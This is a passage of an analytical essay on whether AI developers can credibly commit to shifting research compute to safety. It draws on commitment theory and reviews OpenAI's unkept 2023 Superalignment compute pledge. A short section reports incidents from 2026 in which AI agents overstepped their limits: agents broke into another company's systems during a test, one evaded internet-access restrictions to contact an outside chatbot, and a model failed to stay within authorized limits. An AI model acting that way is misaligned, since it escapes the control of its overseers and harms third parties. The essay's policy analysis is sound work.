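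It may also be unclear when crunch time has begun. Cotra expects AI systems to reach the top score on one set of tests after another as researchers write harder ones, and she doubts that test scores alone will lead anyone to raise the alarm. If a company started making discoveries faster than before, she would consider that a very clear signal, but a very late one. In Gan's scenario, a developer that waited until it was halfway to the most advanced systems would have used up 15 of its 18 months.

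Each delay can seem reasonable by itself. Another month of data would make the decision safer, and one month of redirected labor is a small loss. Wiblin admitted that in a foundation's place he might dither for a long time, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. A developer has less excuse to delay because, unlike a foundation that has spent its money, it can return its chips to capabilities research if the alarm proves false, although the lost months of progress may matter if a rival is close.

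The developer could also choose the signal for switching beforehand. It might promise to switch when its agents work more hours than its researchers do, which happened at OpenAI around June 2026. Any such measure will be crude, and managers who want to delay will find fault with it. Cotra prefers raising the share of AI labor spent on safety step by step, which avoids much of the problem because the whole decision doesn't depend on a single date.

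### The people who made the promise

The people who made the promise may have left or lost influence by the time it falls due. Automation could also leave the researchers whom the pledge attracted with less power to enforce it. A developer that depends on human researchers has to worry that they will resign if it breaks its word, but it can manage without many of them once AI does most of the research. Investors may gain influence over the same period, because the company needs their money for chips.

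This reason has the least evidence. The few people who know how to direct and check thousands of agents may become harder to replace, particularly where human review limits how fast the work can go. Visible danger could also give more influence to the people who had warned of it. New managers sometimes want to keep their predecessors' promises, especially when they share the concerns that led to them.

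### The pauses of 2026

A higher risk of catastrophe could make a developer more willing to switch as crunch time approaches. In the running example, the developer would keep its pledge if it came to believe that breaking the pledge carried a 17 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 12 percent. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high.

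*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that if a catastrophe would destroy both the winner and the loser of the race, waiting doesn't protect a company from its rival's mistakes, so it may as well try to win. This argument is strongest when the winner takes everything and the rival will go ahead just as dangerously whatever anyone else does. Waiting has some value if the company's own haste adds to the danger or its restraint makes the rival slow down.

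In the summer of 2026, two developers paused some of their work in response to visible danger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. About six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

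In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The company said it would also pause other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

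These decisions count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible, but most of them probably required little sacrifice. Gan estimates that even a complete two-week halt would lower one lab's chance of winning the main prize from 33.3 to about 32.5 percent, and the August pauses stopped only part of the work. The September pause could become a much larger sacrifice, because the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Shelving a flagship model costs money, but so does selling one that acts beyond its authority, and a company that cared only about its customers and legal liability might also have shelved it.

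The pauses also came after incidents, whereas a reallocation pledge requires a developer to give up labor earlier, perhaps while its current systems are behaving well and the danger lies in the systems they will help build. A company may be willing to stop a system that has just broken into someone else's computers but unwilling to slow a project that has caused no trouble.

Even an expensive pause may not move labor to safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a developer's compute among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. Stopping a training run frees chips for any of these, and most of the capacity Astra lost in August went to other models. A pause can still help because it gives safety researchers more time before the next system arrives, and Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute. But a developer could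 stop its most dangerous project for months, use the chips to serve customers, and end the pause with the same share of compute going to safety research as before.

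## What makes a commitment binding, and what binding costs

A developer that foresees it will gain 6 units by breaking its pledge can set up a commitment device while it still wants the pledge kept. The device either prevents the developer's future managers from breaking the pledge or attaches a penalty that makes breaking it a bad choice. In the running example, a device that works raises the developer's total from 42 to 46, so the developer should accept any such device whose drawbacks amount to less than 4 units.

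### Ropes and forfeits

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him however much he begs. The song affects him as strongly as it would affect anyone, but he can no longer steer toward it.

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) shows how a penalty can make a commitment binding by changing the incentives of the person who makes it. A buyer hopes to get a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000. Schelling adds that such a device gives up flexibility for nothing unless the other side can see and understand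 it. The same applies to a developer, although its aim is to be trusted rather than to lower a price.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the removal of an option a "hard" commitment device and a change in incentives a "soft" one. For a company, the difference is usually one of degree. A developer that gives away chips for outside safety research can't take them back, but it can buy others, so the gift works like a penalty for breaking the promise, equal to the cost of replacing the chips.

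The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard image of self-binding, and many writers have described political constitutions as self-binding too. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he came to doubt that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making, and pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. Managers who write a pledge into a company's rules likewise bind their successors and colleagues, who may never have agreed with it. The rowers could be trusted to keep Ulysses tied up because they couldn't hear the Sirens' song, but a company's directors and investors would share in the gains from breaking the pledge and would be as tempted as its managers to break it.

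### How large the penalty has to be

Let P be the penalty for breaking the pledge and q the probability that somebody detects the breach and imposes the penalty. Keeping the pledge is worth 36 on the day, and breaking it is worth 42 − qP. The developer keeps the pledge if

P > 6/q

The penalty has to exceed the gain from reneging, R − K, divided by the probability of detection, q. If detection is certain, any penalty above 6 is enough. If the developer would be caught only 30 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 20, and at 10 percent it has to exceed 60.

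Large penalties hurt honest developers when auditors make mistakes. Suppose an auditor catches 30 percent of breaches but also wrongly accuses an honest developer 10 percent of the time. Breaking the pledge then raises the probability of punishment by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 30 units to deter a breach. An honest developer would expect to lose about 3 units to false accusations, leaving about 1 of the 4 units the commitment was worth. If the false accusation rate were above 12 percent and the penalty were large enough to deter a breach, an honest developer would expect to lose more than the commitment was worth.

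### Five questions for any device

The penalty condition takes for granted that there is a clear duty and somebody able and willing to enforce it. Five questions test whether a proposed device meets these requirements:

1. Is the duty measurable?
2. Who would observe a breach?
3. Who imposes the consequence?
4. Can the parties undo the arrangement together?
5. Does it still hold if the developer expects to become too powerful to punish?

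A vague duty gives the promisor a way out. Schelling describes negotiators who undo an opponent's commitment by showing that a phrase such as "proportionate contributions" has several meanings. A developer could do the same to its own pledge if it promised a share for safety without saying what the share was of. A precise number can also be hard to defend if it seems arbitrary. Schelling found it hard to imagine a union firmly committed to a wage of $2.07½, because nobody could say why it should refuse $2.02¼. A developer could likewise defend a round number, or one derived from a principle, more easily than a safety share of 17.3 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors and board committees. But Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety research, so an auditor would have no amount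 to check.

Breaches would probably be hard to detect at present. According to Gan, Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and the company says it plans and assesses its compute as a whole rather than by workload. If a developer doesn't keep records that would reveal a breach, q is low even when its auditors are honest and competent.

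Whoever imposes the consequence needs a reason to go through with it when the time comes. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has to protect its reputation for future claims. An enforcer that deals with many developers over many years has a similar reason to be firm, but one created for a single pledge does not, and it may be under pressure to show that it can be reasonable.

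Contract designers rarely have to consider that a party may become too powerful to punish, but AI developers themselves talk about prizes that could make them that powerful. In the example, a developer that breaks its pledge wins the prize 60 percent of the time. If winning puts it beyond the reach of any court or regulator, the penalty matters only in the other 40 percent of cases and has to exceed 15 even if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is only 30 percent, the penalty has to exceed 50, half the value of the prize. The possibility of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to collect the penalty would push these figures higher. The problem disappears if the developer hands over the money or chips before the race is decided.

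### When both parties want out

Schelling noticed a flaw in the house buyer's bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses. The buyer would then win the bet and the third party would get nothing, so the third party does better by taking the money. The bet only moves the negotiation to somebody else, who may be harder to reach or have less reason to give in.

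A developer's contract has the same flaw. Suppose the developer agrees to pay a foundation 20 units if it doesn't move the promised labor to safety. Detection is certain, so without a release the developer would keep the promise rather than pay, and the foundation would receive nothing. But the developer gains 6 units if the foundation releases it. If it offers 3 of them for the release, a foundation that cares only about money will accept, and each side will be 3 units better off. Contract law generally lets two parties cancel an agreement neither still wants. Recruits and regulators who foresee this will not believe the promise, and the developer is back at 42.

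The remedy is to choose a counterparty that loses when the developer breaks its promise. In the example, breaking the promise adds 60 units of expected harm, of which 51 fall on people outside the company. A faithful representative of those people would want at least 51 to release the developer from its promise, and the developer would pay at most 6, so the two could not agree on a price. The company's investors would be the worst choice, since they share in the gain from breaking the promise and might release the developer for nothing.

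Renegotiation also fails if it costs too much to arrange. Schelling suggested making the bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would be prohibitively expensive. For the developer, any renegotiation cost above 6 units would be enough. He also imagined institutions that would specialize in holding such commitments and would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Both remedies block a release just as effectively when everyone has good reason to want one, which is one of the drawbacks of binding.

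### Commitments that depend on other people

A developer can make a commitment on its own, which Dafoe and colleagues call unilateral, or one that takes effect only when others consent, which they call multilateral. Either kind can be unconditional, or conditional on events or on what others do.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | A large store signs a long lease in a new shopping center before anyone else does | A US state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same |
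| Multilateral | Two developers sign a contract to pay for a joint safety laboratory every year | Two developers agree to maintain a safety share for as long as an inspector finds that both are doing so |

Dafoe and colleagues use an electoral example, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, to show that unilateral conditional promises can amount to a joint unconditional one. Once enough states have signed, every signatory is bound.

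Whether a commitment is conditional can decide whether it works. Suppose the developer's close rival also promises to move labor to safety, which restores the developer's chance of the prize to 60 percent. Keeping its own promise is then worth 60 − 9 = 51. If the rival will keep its promise regardless, the developer can break its own and raise its chance to perhaps 75 percent. Breaking the promise is then worth 75 − 18 = 57, so the temptation is as strong as before. But if the rival will drop its promise as soon as the developer does, breaking the promise brings the developer back to 42, 9 less than keeping it. The same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each gain by betraying the other although both would do better if neither did. Dafoe and colleagues note that one player can solve it by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does.

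Conditional commitments are harder to build because they bind someone to a pattern of behavior rather than a single act. They also require each side to learn what the other is doing in time to respond. If crunch time lasts only a few months, a rival that discovers a breach through a quarterly audit may have little time left to act.

### The cost of being unable to change course

*Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who defended laws so firmly established that even a king could not repeal them. His example was the kings of Persia, for which he cited chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel. In that chapter, officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree designed to trap Daniel. The king spends the rest of the day looking for a way to save him, but he can't revoke the decree and has to send him to the lions. Daniel survives only by a miracle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al.,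 2025) lists rigidity and mistaken commitments among the dangers of AI agents that can bind themselves, and proposes research on limiting that power.

A developer might also have to keep a pledge that no longer did any good. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems at crunch time are useless at safety research. Keeping the pledge would then lower the developer's chance of winning without lowering the risk, and would be worth 45 − 18 = 27 instead of the 36 it is worth when the labor is useful. A commitment with no exceptions is therefore worth 45.1 on average, including the 10 for being believed. If an outsider could verify that the labor was useless and release the developer, the commitment would be worth 46.6, or 1.5 more. Even without exceptions, the commitment is worth 3.1 more than the 42 the developer gets with none, and it would remain better unless the chance of useless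 labor exceeded 44 percent.

Often, though, only the developer knows whether the labor is useful. If it can release itself by saying so, it will say so every time. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this problem for a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. The person divides an amount y between consumption now, c, and savings, k. When planning ahead, the person values a division at

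θU(c) + W(k)

U and W measure the satisfaction from consumption now and from savings, and θ measures how much the person needs to consume now, which they learn only later. When the time comes to choose, temptation reduces the weight on savings, and the person maximizes

θU(c) + βW(k)

with β below 1. If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could specify the right amount of saving for each level of need. Because θ is private, any freedom that lets the person respond to real needs also lets them give in to temptation. The problem is to decide in advance which choices to remove.

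"Commitment vs. Flexibility" shows that the best commitment always includes a minimum level of savings. A person who reports the greatest need to spend now would, if free to choose, save less than the planner would want at any level of need, so ruling out that choice does no harm. Under a condition on how needs are distributed, the best possible rule is a minimum with complete freedom above it. In a version with two levels of need, requiring the same savings in both cases is best when β, the weight that temptation leaves on savings, is no greater than the lower need divided by the higher. With needs of 0.8 and 1.2, that threshold is two thirds. The person should keep less freedom when temptation is stronger relative to the variation in real needs.

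Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to caps on government spending. For an AI developer, the corresponding rule is a minimum share of research labor for safety, which managers may exceed but not reduce. The analogy holds only if whoever decides at crunch time gives safety less weight than the planner did but otherwise shares the planner's aims. Setting the minimum also requires some idea of what the developer might learn, and nobody has much experience of crunch time to draw on.

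A floor need not be absolute. *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of the original results and showed that the best commitment can include "money-burning", in which the person has to give up resources to make a particular choice. A penalty of 10 for breaking the developer's pledge is an example. If safety labor is useful, the developer would gain only 6 by breaking the pledge, so it keeps it. If the labor is useless, it would gain 15, so it breaks the pledge and accepts the penalty. This is worth 45.6 on average, which is more than the rigid commitment, and nobody has to verify whether the labor is useful. Any penalty between 6 and 15 has the same effect on the developer's choices, as does any between 20 and 50 if the chance of detection is 30 percent. A larger penalty isn't necessarily better, because above these ranges the developer would keep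 the pledge even when the labor is useless.

### Fixing a safety share before anyone knows how to use it

Gan's model of frontier compute gives an idea of how much a real developer might lose through rigidity. One lab divides a growing stock of chips, at first giving 50 percent to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance that humans permanently lose control over AI, under two limits. The first caps the service customers lose, in the main case at 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months of rapid progress. The second is that no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, which represents a rival about a year behind.

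If customers give up the compute, the lab can raise the safety share to a constant 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. The schedules behind the falls to 51 and 14 percent described earlier put more of the safety research at the beginning, with the same total loss to customers. In the 75 percent case, more than a third of compute goes to safety at the start, and the share returns to 5 percent halfway through the gains in capability. Customers lose less from an early cut because there are fewer chips and the models are weaker. A promise of one constant percentage is simple to state and check, but in this scenario it leaves the probability of catastrophe almost seven percentage points higher than the early schedule does. The early schedule would also leave less of the promise to be kept toward the end, when the developer may have become harder to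 punish.

Gan then considers a regulator that must commit to constant shares before it knows how safety research works. He examines 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, and whether it also advances capabilities, among other things. The regulator chooses the shares that minimize its worst shortfall relative to what it would have chosen had it known the truth. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the shortfall is at most 0.28 percentage points of catastrophe probability. Customers lose the same amount under a given allocation in all ten cases, so the regulator knows in advance which allocations keep that loss acceptable. The allocations also rank in nearly the same order in each case.

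If safety work does advance capabilities, the shortfall reaches 5.9 points when customers can use all the chips that research frees at the end, and between 7.2 and 10.7 points in a dozen variants with other parameter values. In these cases the regulator commits to too little safety work. An informed regulator would have chosen more, because the work partly makes up for the delay it causes. A minimum share avoids some of this loss because the lab can exceed it, provided that it wants to.

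These results depend on assumptions to different degrees. The starting probability of 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the group's judgment that a safety-focused regime would lower the figure to 40 percent. The drops to 51 and 14 percent therefore follow from judgments rather than measurements. The regulator knows the cost in advance when safety work doesn't advance capabilities because of how the model is structured. The finding that the shortfall is small comes from calculations for ten invented technologies and a limited set of constant shares. A small shortfall also doesn't mean that the committed share makes anyone safe. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the share chosen in the main case leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe, and knowing the truth in advance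 would hardly have helped.

Gan also assumes that the regulator can observe how the lab uses its compute and enforce the division, and that the lab has no aims of its own. Such a lab would never be tempted to renege, so the model can estimate what a binding commitment costs but can't show how to make one binding.

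## Public pledges and the case of OpenAI's 20 percent

A public promise is the simplest commitment device a developer can use. It needs no trustee or contract, and the only penalty for breaking it is that people trust the developer less. Whether that penalty is large enough to deter a breach depends mainly on how much the developer expects to need their trust.

### How a reputation can enforce a promise

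Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out the size of this penalty for a central bank that promises low inflation. A central bank can gain from inflation that takes people by surprise, because it raises employment for a while and reduces the real value of government debt. In their model, the bank's cost in each period is

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

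Here π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, a measures the harm from inflation, and b measures the benefit of a surprise. A bank with no reputation to protect chooses inflation of b/a. People expect this, so the bank incurs a loss of b²/2a without the benefit of a surprise. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, its loss would be zero. If people expected zero inflation and the bank then chose b/a, it would have a net gain of b²/2a.

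After a breach, people in the model expect inflation of b/a for one period and then trust the bank again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation therefore gains b²/2a now and loses the same amount in the next period. The bank gives the next period a weight δ below 1, so the gain always exceeds the loss and the promise fails. A less ambitious promise can hold, because as the promised rate rises toward b/a, the gain from breaking the promise shrinks faster than the loss. The lowest inflation that the bank can credibly promise is

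(b/a) × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

With δ at 0.9, this is about 5 percent of the inflation that people would get from a bank with no reputation.

Suppose the developer in the running example faces the same choice in every period. Breaking its pledge gains it 6 now. If nobody believes it from then on, it earns 42 in each later period instead of 46, a loss of 4. It keeps the pledge if

4 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6

which requires δ to be at least 0.6. A single period of distrust would never be enough, but two periods would be if δ is 0.9. A harsher reaction would also restrain less patient developers. Suppose regulators respond to the breach by forcing the developer to move the labor to safety anyway, and nobody gives it credit for doing so. It then earns 36 in each later period instead of 46, a loss of 10, and the pledge holds if δ is at least 0.375.

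Both thresholds apply only if people notice the breach. If the breach has only a 30 percent chance of becoming public, the expected loss from distrust falls from 4 to 1.2 per period, and δ has to be at least 0.83.

### The last round

Barro and Gordon note that this kind of enforcement breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. In that round the promisor has no future trust to lose, so everybody expects it to break its promise. It therefore has no trust to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

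If the end is uncertain, the decision to keep the pledge depends on the chance of another comparable round. A developer that values the next period at 0.9 of this one, and sees the same chance p of another round each time, effectively weights the next round by 0.9 × p. If it would lose 4 per round after a breach, it breaks the pledge when p is below 67 percent. Even if it would lose 10 per round, it breaks the pledge when p is below 42 percent.

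Crunch time may look much like the last round of a repeated game. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez tells listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, and that 2027 may be the last year most people can make a difference. She is urging them to work on AI safety, but an executive who believed the same thing could conclude that a good reputation will be worth little in 2029.

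The central bank's problem also gets worse in emergencies. Barro and Gordon expect a government at war to inflate more, because it gains more from surprise inflation and cares less about the future. In one version of their model, the bank accepts some loss in quiet times by keeping inflation unexpectedly low, and the credibility it gains lets it surprise people in an emergency. A reallocation pledge requires the opposite, because the developer has to keep it during the emergency.

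Crunch time need not be the last round for every purpose, though, because a company that comes through it will still want customers, investors and government permission. There may also be several rounds before the end if people can see every quarter how the company divides its labor. Both give the company some reason to keep its pledge, but that reason weakens as the end approaches.

### What OpenAI promised in 2023

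OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind on July 5, 2023, when it announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of compute. This was an early version of the plan to turn AI labor toward safety.

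In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Journalists immediately interpreted the pledge in different ways. The South China Morning Post reported that the company was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could include future purchases. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described the pledge as a fifth of "today's secured computing power". Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

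The words "to date" make The Decoder's reading the more natural one, and under that reading the promise is far smaller than it sounds. Suppose, in an invented example, that the company uses 1 unit of compute in the first year and triples its use each year after that. Over four years it uses 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. In the table, the first year's unit represents the compute secured by July 2023.

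| Reading of the promise | Units for alignment in years 1 to 4 | Share of all 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute every year | 0.2, 0.6, 1.8, 5.4 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount every year | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount once, spread evenly | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.17 | 0.5% |

A company that reads its pledge in the narrowest way also has a reason to wait. Providing 0.17 units would take 17 percent of its compute in the first year but only 0.6 percent in the fourth. By delivering late, it could technically keep its promise while giving up very little of its compute, but the amount would no longer support much research relative to the systems it was building.

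It was also unclear who would receive the compute. In the opening paragraph of its announcement, OpenAI introduced the team and dedicated the compute to "this effort". It later called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it also described the new work as additional to its existing work on preventing misuse and making current models such as ChatGPT safe. The compute was therefore for aligning superintelligence, whichever team did the work, and not for everything the company called safety.

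### What happened to the team

In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left the company. Leike then wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Less than a year after announcing the team, OpenAI disbanded it and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

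The only accounts of how much compute the team received come from anonymous sources. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. They said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

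One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the fourth year. A later *New Yorker* investigation, as summarized by Tech Brew, reported that the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The summary does not specify what total that percentage is based on. If it was the compute of July 2023, the team received less than half of what even the narrow promise would have provided if spread evenly, though the figure matches the early years of the back-loaded version.

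Several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research. OpenAI replied in the summer of 2024 that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety over several years, that it had always meant this for work across the company and not for one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment.

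The 2023 announcement partly supports this reply, since OpenAI had said that many teams would contribute. But the reply broadened the purpose from aligning superintelligence to AI safety in general, which could include the work on current models that OpenAI had described as separate. Outsiders would need to know how much compute the company had in July 2023, and how much it has used for each purpose since then, to check whether it kept even the broader promise. The pledge's four-year period does not end until July 2027.

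In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That overhead comes from monitoring present systems, so it does not show that the company kept a promise to research future ones.

### Time inconsistency, vagueness or insincerity

Vagueness is the easiest charge to establish, because anyone can read the announcement. The vagueness probably also benefited OpenAI. The announcement invited machine-learning researchers to apply for jobs, and a recruit who took 20 percent to mean a fifth of the company's compute each year would have thought OpenAI was promising up to forty times as much as the narrowest reading required. In the running example, the company could gain most of the 10 units for being believed while taking on a much smaller obligation.

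The reported refusals also look like time inconsistency. A company that reallocates its chips every quarter chooses whatever use seems best at the time, and the government in Kydland and Prescott's example cancels patents by the same reasoning. The competition for chips was also foreseeable. ChatGPT had been public for seven months when OpenAI made the promise, so a surge in demand for its products can hardly have been a surprise. An internal plan from July 2023 that set aside compute for the team, followed by quarterly decisions to use that compute elsewhere, would be strong evidence of time inconsistency.

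No public evidence shows that OpenAI's pledge was insincere. For example, no messages have emerged from before the announcement in which executives agreed on a figure they did not intend to reach. OpenAI also put a cofounder in charge, which suggests that at least some of its leaders intended to keep the pledge.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, and sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. If they are right, a change in who held power partly explains the trouble. But another source said that the problems had existed from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's loss of influence cannot be the main cause, and OpenAI either never planned to provide the compute early or gave priority to the first competing demands.

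The company may also have changed its mind about which research to do. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied much more on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. Such a change could justify moving compute if the team's results had prompted it. But the sources say the refusals came first, and one said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

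Most plausibly, OpenAI made a vague promise that at least some of its leaders meant, then found it easier each quarter to postpone delivery. If so, the case is evidence against relying on reputation to enforce such promises. In 2023 OpenAI could expect years of further recruiting and dealing with regulators, so the last-round problem hardly applied. It still did not deliver the compute, perhaps because outsiders could not see the budget and learned of the shortage only after the team was gone.

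### The retreat from pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Some companies made the pause depend on what competitors did. These were promises to stop work, so the finding does not show that any company broke a promise about its safety share.

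Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The index therefore does not cover the pauses of August and September. The best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The grades rest on judgment and should be treated with caution, because the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and several of the reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The finding about pledges is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

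When all the leading developers back away from their pledges together, each one's reputation suffers less. A researcher who wants to leave a company that broke its word has no obviously better one to join. People can also come to distrust promises that nobody has yet broken. After Anthropic revised its policy, the blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another.

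### Schedules that rise in steps

The clearest lesson from the OpenAI case is that the promise should include a schedule that gives a percentage for each date and states what it is a percentage of. The percentages could rise in steps, as Cotra prefers. For example, a developer that gives 6 percent of its research compute to safety could reach 30 percent by adding 4 percentage points a quarter for six quarters.

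Growth in compute would make the steps easier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity added worldwide is doubling every nine months, or growing about 26 percent a quarter. If the developer's research compute grew at that rate from 100 units, the first step would raise safety compute from 6 units to 12.6, while capabilities compute would still grow from 94 to about 113. Even in the last step, from 26 to 30 percent, capabilities compute would grow by about 19 percent. Going from 6 to 30 percent in a single quarter would cut capabilities compute by 6 percent. Under the gradual schedule, no capabilities team has to give up chips it already has, although the developer still falls behind a rival that gives safety none of its growth.

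A missed step would also warn people while they could still respond. But a developer that keeps the first few promises has shown only that it will keep easy ones. Barro and Gordon mention models by other economists in which the public does not know a policymaker's goals and tries to infer them from the policymaker's actions. In such a situation, a developer that intends to break its promise at crunch time has good reason to keep its earlier ones.

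A schedule could instead depend on what AI can do. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, proposes that developers commit to devoting 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and more as it advances further. The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost.

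The 205-point figure comes from a rough comparison between the worst nuclear accident, estimated to have caused $700 billion in damage, and the most damaging AI attack so far, estimated at $3 to $6 billion when the strongest public model scored 169. The calculation assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, which the author admits is a heavy simplification. The 36 points from 169 to 205 would then be about seven doublings, raising the damage to between $440 billion and $880 billion.

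One advantage of this trigger is that an outside organization calculates the index. But the record score in November 2026 was 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so by the proposal's assumption AI would be about 70 times as dangerous before the 25 percent commitment took effect. A schedule would need earlier steps to be of much use. A developer could also keep its best model for internal research, where it would have no public score to set off the trigger.

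The effect of a pledge depends partly on how the remaining compute can be used. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also uses 25 percent, as an example of a legal minimum for transparent safety research, but combines it with a minimum of 70 percent for serving customers. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, whereas a promise that only sets aside 25 percent for safety could leave almost 75 percent for capabilities research. ptd concedes that the LessWrong proposal is far too weak compared with such plans, but defends it as something companies might accept. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise want thresholds that would trigger a shift of resources toward safer work, and argue that the shift will be impossible without preparation now.

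### Regular reports

A schedule does little to constrain a developer if nobody can tell whether the developer is following it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer log all its computing work, classify it, and publish the share in each category, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's example, 64 percent goes to capabilities research and 4 percent to research that does little for capabilities. The developer would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research, and an external auditor would check the whole report.

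Dean and Larsen want developers to publish these reports in documents where false statements have consequences, at first in the safety framework that California law requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully. They admit that their basic method would not withstand a determined effort to mislead, and estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, auditors could distinguish a 25 percent share for safety from a 10 percent share, but could not confirm that a developer reporting 4 percent had used any compute for safety.

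Frequent reports would also spare honest developers some false accusations. Stokey makes the related point that a reputation breaks down less often when a policy is easier to monitor.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced agreements in November 2026 with four independent evaluators, who will study its models, training runs and safeguards. None of the tasks described in the article is to check how the company divides its compute.

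### Employees as enforcers

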